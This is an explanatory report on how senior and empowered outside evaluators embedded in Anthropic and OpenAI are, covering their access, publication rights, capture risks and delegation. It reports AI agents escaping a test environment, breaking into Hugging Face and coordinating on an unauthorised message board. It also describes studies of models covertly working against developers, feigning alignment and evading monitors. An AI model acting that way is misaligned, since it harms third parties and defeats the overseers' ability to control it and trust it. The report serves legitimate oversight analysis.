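# How Senior Should Outside Monitors Inside AI Companies Be?

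## What is an embedded monitor, and what does "senior" mean?

An embedded monitor is someone an outside body places inside an organisation, for weeks or longer, to watch it, assess it or keep in touch with it. Bank regulators station examiners inside large banks. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, armed forces exchange liaison officers, and courts sometimes appoint monitors to companies that have broken the law. Since autumn 2026, two leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have let outsiders in under roughly similar arrangements.

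The principal is the body that sends the monitor and for which the monitor acts. The host is the organisation that receives the monitor. In October 2026, six employees of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, took up office space at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In this case, METR is the principal and Anthropic is the host. An embedded evaluator is a monitor who assesses an AI developer's models or safety practices. OpenAI uses the term "embedded assessor".

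How senior an embedded monitor should be is an open question. A principal can send someone with the authority to speak for it on the spot, or someone who watches and reports back to people outside the company who hold that authority. The difference matters mainly when something goes wrong and there are only hours to respond.

### What each kind of monitor is sent to do

An evaluator usually tests an AI model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing what it does, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and others for bad behaviour such as lying. Evaluators may also examine the company's safety procedures. They report their findings, and somebody else decides what to do about them.

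An auditor compares the host's conduct with an existing standard and gives an opinion that outsiders will rely on. This role demands more of the arrangement, because the auditor needs enough access to support the opinion and enough freedom to state it when it is unwelcome.

Supervisors act for a public authority. They also judge the host, but they can press or order it to change course because the law gives their authority that power. A liaison carries information between two organisations and helps them work together, but is not expected to judge the host.

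One person can do several of these jobs, and people who design such posts often give them the name of one job and the duties of another. The duties are worth checking because they determine whether the person needs authority. An evaluator can do good work without any, but a supervisor can't supervise without it.

### Four things that "senior" can mean

Rank is the monitor's grade and standing in the principal's own hierarchy. Mandate is what the monitor may demand, decide or disclose without first asking the principal. The two tend to rise together, so people treat them as the same thing, but a principal can set them separately. Hospitals let a newly qualified nurse call the resuscitation team without a consultant's permission, which gives someone of low rank a broad mandate in one narrow, urgent matter. A principal can also send its most distinguished scientist with permission only to observe.

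Technical experience is the ability to see from logs, code and training records that something is wrong, and to tell a serious fault from a minor one. It is separate from rank, and a 26-year-old engineer may have far more of it than a head of policy.

According to Clubic's article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's requirements for outside evaluators are expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. They do not include rank. Expertise includes understanding how an evaluation can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. In this report, that expertise counts as technical experience, and access and freedom to publish are part of the mandate.

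The last sense of "senior" is standing with the host's staff, meaning whether engineers answer the monitor's messages and mention things that aren't written down. A principal can't confer this standing by promoting the monitor, but the host can damage it, even unintentionally. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an engineer who has followed the story has a reason to hesitate before talking to any evaluator, however senior.

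### Three powers

A mandate can include three powers. The power to demand information covers documents, logs, systems and interviews. The power to decide or commit lets the monitor bind the principal by accepting the host's explanation, agreeing to a remedy, declaring an event a safety incident, or promising a particular response. The power to disclose lets the monitor tell a regulator, another company or the public what has happened.

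Each can take two forms. Either the monitor uses the power on their own judgement, or they must call the principal first.

The principal does not create these powers alone. Access depends on the host's consent or on a law, and confidentiality agreements limit disclosure. The principal does control whether its monitor must ask permission before acting. Only the host's agreement or a law can give the monitor the power to order the host to do something, such as stop a training run, so the principal cannot confer that power by promoting its monitor to director.

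### Thursday evening

Suppose that at seven on a Thursday evening, an embedded evaluator learns in a chance conversation with an engineer that someone switched off monitoring during a training run. The monitoring software records what the model does while it learns and flags suspicious behaviour. The run is paused and resumes at eight the next morning, and the engineer does not know whether the monitoring will be back on by then.

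Suppose first that the evaluator is junior and has a narrow mandate. She can open the records her account allows, ask who turned the monitoring off and why, note the times, and urge the host's safety staff to investigate that night. If they tell her it can wait until Monday, she can do little to press them. She cannot give her organisation's view on restarting without monitoring, because it has not yet taken a position. She also cannot accept a compromise or tell anyone else outside the host, so she calls her manager. If the manager answers and has the authority to act, most of her disadvantage may be gone by nine o'clock, but if the manager is on a long flight, the run restarts before her organisation has a position.

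A senior evaluator with a broad mandate can go straight to the head of training and demand the logs and an explanation. He can state, as his organisation's position, that a restart without monitoring would breach the host's safety commitments and that the organisation will report it as a breach. He can also settle the matter by agreeing that the run may resume at ten instead of eight, with monitoring on, provided that the host's staff examine the unrecorded period. If his agreement with the host allows it, he can notify a regulator that night. He still cannot stop the run, and the head of training may hear him out and refuse.

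He may also be wrong. Perhaps a faulty logging server was slowing everything down, and a backup system recorded the whole run. A senior person who commits the principal at ten at night is relying on what he learned about another organization's systems in one evening. The junior evaluator's phone call takes time, but it brings in a second opinion.

The gap between the two is therefore smaller when the principal keeps someone on call or has written down in advance what its evaluator may do in such a case. It widens again if confidentiality rules stop the evaluator from telling colleagues the details. Clubic noted, for example, that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. All of this assumes that the evaluator heard about the monitoring on Thursday, which required an engineer willing to mention it in passing and an evaluator with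 enough technical experience to see why the remark mattered.

### How the practice reached AI companies

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and took its present name in December 2023. The team had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some observers took it for the industry's auditor. METR denied this, saying that it had never claimed to audit anything and that people should regard the work as informal pilots or research collaboration. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of the work. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final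 version. Of the three powers, METR had a little access and, by its own description, neither of the others.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in 2024 that she did not want the public to think METR officially oversaw the AI labs and would raise the alarm. METR was short of staff, she said, but the bigger obstacle was the companies' limited willingness to share access and information, especially for work that would take METR less labour than a full evaluation. One example she gave of such work was embedding a METR employee in a lab to observe its processes.

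Access then grew in steps. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. During 2026, its staff also spent three-week stretches probing the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of hacking ability had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI let in three senior outsiders to investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Hjalmar Wijk was chief scientist at METR and Ryan Greenblatt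 was chief scientist at Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. Ajeya Cotra also came from METR.

Their mandate was narrow. They had six days on the premises and examined events from 26 June to 13 July in an episode that lasted about two months. OpenAI dictated the terms, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Six days is too short to count as embedding, but the case is good evidence that an eminent visitor can still have a narrow mandate. Technical experience also mattered, because the investigators used AI models to help with the analysis and someone had to know enough to distrust them. Wijk found those models "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

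OpenAI's own report describes an episode similar to the Thursday evening. The agents had reached the open internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is impossible to know whether an embedded monitor would have heard of those signals in May, or taken them more seriously than the staff did. After the incident, METR pressed for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. By then it had documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

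The proposal for permanent placements came from a host company, Anthropic. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. His first step was for every leading developer to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic would do so at once, without waiting for the others. Employee-like access means roughly the same access to the host's tools, documents and staff as an employee doing similar work. Amodei specified desks, badges, company laptops and mostly the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk assessors,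 The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised the evaluators a right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

The duties in the essay combine an auditor's work, checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, with an evaluator's, assessing how training shapes a model. Amodei cited the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent, but they are backed by a public authority, while a nonprofit's staff rely on a contract.

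Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post that Secondo Piano News reproduced. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the terms weaker than Altman's pledge. By then a White House accord had also encouraged companies to work with outside evaluators, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators.

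### Capture

A monitor who stays for months risks capture, which is a drift towards serving the host's interests. Someone who visits for six days mostly avoids this risk. Job prospects can lead to capture, because the host pays well and is hiring, so the monitor avoids making enemies there. Daily familiarity can too, because someone who eats lunch with the engineers comes to share their sense of what is normal, and may do so without being dishonest.

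Both routes are open in AI evaluation, which is a small field. NPR reported that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it needs access to their unreleased models and uses computing power they provide for free. Apart from that computing power and access, it takes no payment from them. It rents space in a research centre that also houses some of the companies' staff, and some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have encountered the companies before. Experts also told Reuters that the companies choose their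 own evaluators.

So people with technical experience tend to have ties to the industry, and the informal contact that earns a monitor standing with the host's staff can also lead to capture. On the Thursday evening, a captured evaluator hears that the monitoring was off and accepts the first reassuring explanation from an engineer he likes. If he has a broad mandate, he accepts it on his organisation's behalf. If he has to report such matters to his organisation, a colleague who has never met the engineer may still ask to see the logs, but only if the evaluator thinks the matter is worth reporting.

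## What can the outsiders now inside Anthropic and OpenAI see, decide and publish?

METR's placement at Anthropic gives outsiders the most freedom of any the two companies announced in autumn 2026. The six METR employees have received roughly what Amodei promised in September, including company laptops and internal access. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. An engineer who tells one of the six about a monitoring failure is therefore doing what the company encourages. That encouragement may matter more than the evaluator's job title, at least to engineers who believe the company means it.

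According to Reuters, the outside evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's internal design). UA.News instead lists these as kinds of information that Anthropic may cut from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators can take the architecture into account only if they have seen it. If they have seen it but may not publish it, readers have to trust any conclusion that depends on it.

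Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can redact specified kinds of information before publication, but the agreed categories are narrow. METR may object publicly to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR told Reuters that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Reuters did not mention anyone who would rule on a disputed redaction, so METR's remedy appears to be to complain publicly.

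In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore read that material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions it can use. This reasoning supports access and publication but leaves open who acts on an unfavorable conclusion.

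Neither Reuters nor UA.News reports that the six have authority to accept a remedy on METR's behalf or to declare an event a safety incident. METR may have given them some of this authority in its internal instructions.

The wall between the six and their METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects makes it harder to settle who decides. METR already limited which staff could see what before the embedding began. Its confidentiality policy, which METR (2026) described in February, sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. If the same practice covers the embedded team, an evaluator can't take an urgent worry to just any senior colleague. If the principal keeps the authority to act outside the host, at least one senior person there must be allowed to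 know everything the evaluator sees, and must answer when the evaluator calls.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only organization in the top one. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with much the same publication rights. As Reuters described them, none of the tiers gives evaluators decision-making power.

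SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights once the review is done. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before. But the company then judges whether an evaluator has earned a broader mandate, so an evaluator who wants one has a reason to avoid offending the company.

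Accenture's position is more awkward. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to see whether they misbehave, and assess whether they act as intended. Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet the equity condition and still have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer, because it is a large consulting firm that earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A senior Accenture partner placed inside Anthropic might feel this pressure more strongly than a junior tester, since partners are usually responsible for client relationships.

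METR has less to lose in this respect because it is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It could afford to stop working with one developer, though it could not easily replace the access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a separate task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" to its internal models and systems and, depending on the evaluation, "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Those resources include source code, training data, monitoring records, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). In its announcement, OpenAI also kept the right to redact confidential information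 and request delays in publication.

Apollo has the most detailed terms. It is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The team will test four claims, quoted by thezvi: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what it could show.

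The limits on talking to staff are tighter. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also cannot publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

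The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers misremember things and an assessor who publishes a lunchtime remark as fact could mislead the public and embarrass the person who made it. But under the rule, the company also learns in advance exactly which remarks worry its assessors. On the Thursday evening, a METR evaluator at Anthropic could hear the engineer out and then look for the logs. An Apollo assessor at OpenAI would first need to check whether she was on the list. If she wasn't, he would have to involve the company before he learned the details, and an engineer who knew that might say nothing. None of the reported terms relaxes the rule for a more senior assessor.

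METR's task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success.) METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run only, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

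Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training. It has access to selected models, the tests and their results, and researchers whom OpenAI has approved. It is not allowed to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious restriction because those may be OpenAI's most capable models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

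Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will watch training runs, help to debug unwanted behaviour and try to improve alignment. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This looked a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire is there mostly to help OpenAI, so it is closer to a technical consultant than to an auditor.

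The table compares these arrangements on the three powers a mandate can include. "None reported" means the published descriptions of the terms don't mention that power.

| Arrangement | People and length | Power to demand information | Power to decide or commit | Power to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Broad: about the same as internal risk staff, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | None reported | Broad: no veto, narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
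| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Narrow: one chapter of a risk report | None reported | Weak: needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Not reported | More limited than METR's | None reported | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Partial: selected models, data and records, approved staff | None reported | Partial: two reports, with redactions and an attestation rule for what staff say |
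| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Partial: one large training run, with freedom to set priorities within it | None reported | Partial: redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, follow-up planned | Narrow: selected models, one family of tests, approved staff | None reported | Weak: nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | None reported | Partial: results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

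The entries in the decisions column are all the same. Any differences in rank among these people have not led to any reported difference in what they may decide alone.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Altman said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told public radio that the November terms fell well short. She said that each assessor's access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she said of the messaging system where staff discuss their work. An evaluator who can read Slack may find problems that nobody has written up yet, such as a broken monitor that an engineer has complained about, without having to be introduced to the engineer.

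Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. In thezvi's view, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. Mother Jones was harsher, objecting that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each group and, in many cases, approve individual members of the group's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which may affect its tone, but its account of Apollo's restrictions agrees with the other accounts.

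In response to the limits, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening up some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for judging important safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time". The company also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a procedure for them to get its statement on things they learn informally.

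These are fair points about a pilot programme, but they don't show that OpenAI kept the original promise. An OpenAI employee can write to almost anyone in the company without a procedure, and Altman's phrase fits the November terms only if it means something much weaker than it did at Anthropic a month earlier. The lack of common standards doesn't explain the gap either, because Anthropic had none to follow when it gave METR more. A better defence would be that OpenAI wants to learn from short engagements before it allows longer ones. The planned follow-up with Transluce and the unsettled second assessment with METR will be an early test of that.

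### Who settled the terms?

The companies and the evaluators negotiated over these powers during the autumn. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear that the findings could leak trade secrets. Amodei had promised a month earlier that evaluators could publish without editorial control, so Anthropic's negotiators seem to have offered less independence at first than he had promised. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

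On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time and be open about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, it also wanted access to a developer's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's terms meet much of what METR asked for. OpenAI's list of approved employees and its requirement to bring the company into unplanned conversations are hard to reconcile with the request for private interviews.

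Nobody has published an account of who negotiated the terms. The available evidence suggests that it was the organisations and their leaders more than the people who would work inside the companies. OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations and said that it had developed the procedures with input from the assessors. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope during his last week there. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", given what Altman had already promised. His account suggests that the auditors could influence the details, but that someone above them had set the main terms.

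METR also manages its public statements centrally. It applies a common transparency policy to its reviews, so individual evaluators do not have to work out what to say about redactions. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident. He had not been one of the three people who investigated at OpenAI.

Reuters reported the number of people at Anthropic (six), their equipment and their limits, but not their job titles. The Apollo announcement likewise gives a headcount of six. The public debate has been almost entirely about access and publication, and has not featured any document that sets these evaluators' rank or says what they may agree to without consulting their own organizations. METR and Apollo may have careful internal rules on this. Or nobody may have thought much about it, because an evaluator who writes a report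 after several weeks seldom needs to commit anyone to anything at short notice.

### Shorter placements before the embedding

The earlier visits were small. METR sent one staff member for the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, published in March 2026. The one at OpenAI, published in October, involved one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. After the Hugging Face incident, three investigators spent two days on site at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

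METR also ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026 to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

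The scale of outsiders' work has changed fast. By rough arithmetic, the March visit took three person-weeks and the later one at OpenAI took six. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks. After the Hugging Face incident, three investigators spent six days on site, or 18 person-days. Two of them were chief scientists, but their seniority did not make up for having too few people. The volume of material forced the team to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they distrusted.

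A larger assessment at Anthropic came between the short visits and the permanent team. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is just under 30 person-weeks. The dates overlap with the arrival of the six embedded evaluators, but this was a separate project on different terms. It led to the most revealing reports of the autumn.

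### What METR's reports achieved

METR published its autumn reports on Anthropic under varying terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but redacted nothing. METR changed only minor wording and clarified or improved a few points after Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, but they judged the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

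Even as METR's founder, Barnes needed Anthropic's permission to publish, because she and her colleagues had begun their review before Anthropic announced its new terms. A junior member of the embedded team now has a stronger right to publish on METR's behalf than Barnes had in that review, provided METR approves the text.

Two reports from the eleven-week project followed on 5 November. The first estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast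 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the older scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Outsiders could hardly have made these estimates without inside access, because METR drew on benchmark results for unreleased models, information on staffing and computing power, and informal Slack polls of employees. In those polls and in interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Self-reports like these are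 weak evidence of output, but they show how people inside the company see their work. Even with this access, METR identified the unreleased models by codenames that Anthropic had supplied, and it understood that Anthropic's staff used different ones.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much wider right than the one it later accepted for the embedded team. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what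 they covered. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis mattered most for forecasting, because bottlenecks would show whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

Anthropic left the October review untouched despite holding a veto, more likely because the reviewers had seen much less than because they had more freedom. The November team had looked at the company's most sensitive data, and a report based on such data contains more that a company wants to hide. Employee-like access may therefore lead to more redactions, even under narrower rules, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company has been.

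Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. But he thought that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and worsen the risks METR was worried about. His argument has force because some of the evidence for the danger could also help others produce it. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much of the withheld material was dangerous to share.

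Ajeya Cotra had made the opposing case six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), which warned against relying on the private judgement of outside evaluators. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that someone could simply verify, she wrote, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. Until a field has an agreed standard that auditors can apply in private, other researchers need to see the evidence so that they can argue about what the standard should be. On that view, an embedded evaluator's seniority is a poor substitute for data, because nobody else can test the evaluator's opinion, however eminent they are.

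The second November report shows that access let outsiders criticise a company's public account even when much of the evidence stayed private. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with the fuller version it kept private. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

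Anthropic said publicly that AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Making that correction required access to the private version, careful reading and the right to publish, but it did not require a senior reader.

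The correction was also slow. METR published its judgement on the July models sixteen weeks after the date in question. That pace is reasonable for a long investigation with wide uncertainties, but it would not help the evaluator on the Thursday evening.

Giving an embedded evaluator the authority to declare the threshold crossed might not have helped much here either. The evaluator would have had to rule on the evidence, and METR noted that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put that evidence together. Cotra, giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's formal review of the July models had called this only "plausible". The two statements concern different dates, but they also show how much further a well-informed individual may go than the organisation is ready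 to go in a formal statement.

A few days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's reports may have made it harder for Anthropic to delay this admission, but Anthropic chose when to make it and on what grounds.

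## Should the person inside be able to speak for the organisation that sent them?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms let an embedded evaluator commit their own organisation to a position on the spot. METR or Apollo could grant that authority without asking the host, because it covers only their own positions. Economists have studied this choice for decades as "delegation", usually in company divisions or government ministries. In their models, whether to delegate depends mostly on how far the evaluator's aims differ from those of the organisation that sent them, and on how much that organisation can find out in time to decide for itself.

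### What the principal gains by delegating

The clearest benefit of letting the person inside speak for the organisation is speed. On the Thursday evening, there are thirteen hours between the engineer's remark and the restart, and most people are asleep for eight of them. An evaluator who can state METR's position can respond without waiting for colleagues to wake up. Speed hardly matters for the reports METR published in the autumn, which took weeks, but it could determine what happens to a training run.

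Some of what an evaluator knows is also hard to convey by phone. He may have noticed that an engineer lowered her voice, or that the head of training answered a different question from the one he asked. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call such information soft, meaning that the listener cannot verify it and can only treat it as a suggestion. Hard information, such as a log file, can be checked by the listener. The confidentiality wall around METR's team at Anthropic may turn some hard information into soft, because an evaluator who can't show a log to a colleague outside the team can only describe it.

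Authority may also help a monitor get meetings with senior staff. A head of training has more reason to meet someone who can settle a matter than someone who must check each statement with their own organisation. This is plausible but hard to verify, and the AI company could get much the same result by telling its executives to take calls from evaluators of any rank.

### Formal and real authority

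Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent have to choose a project. Some projects would do serious harm, and at first neither person can tell the projects apart. Each can spend effort to learn more. A principal who learns the facts picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommended. If she learns nothing, the agent has real authority without formal authority, because she approves his recommendation rather than risk a much worse outcome by choosing blindly.

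Something similar probably happens when the junior evaluator phones her manager. The manager hasn't seen the logs, has heard one account of events and must respond before eight in the morning. Unless something in the account sounds wrong, the manager will approve what the evaluator proposes, so the evaluator will still have decided METR's position, but two hours later and in the manager's name. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates less when a decision is urgent or when she has many subordinates to oversee. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once they receive it. So if METR wants its manager's approval to be a real check, it has to keep the manager informed before anything goes wrong.

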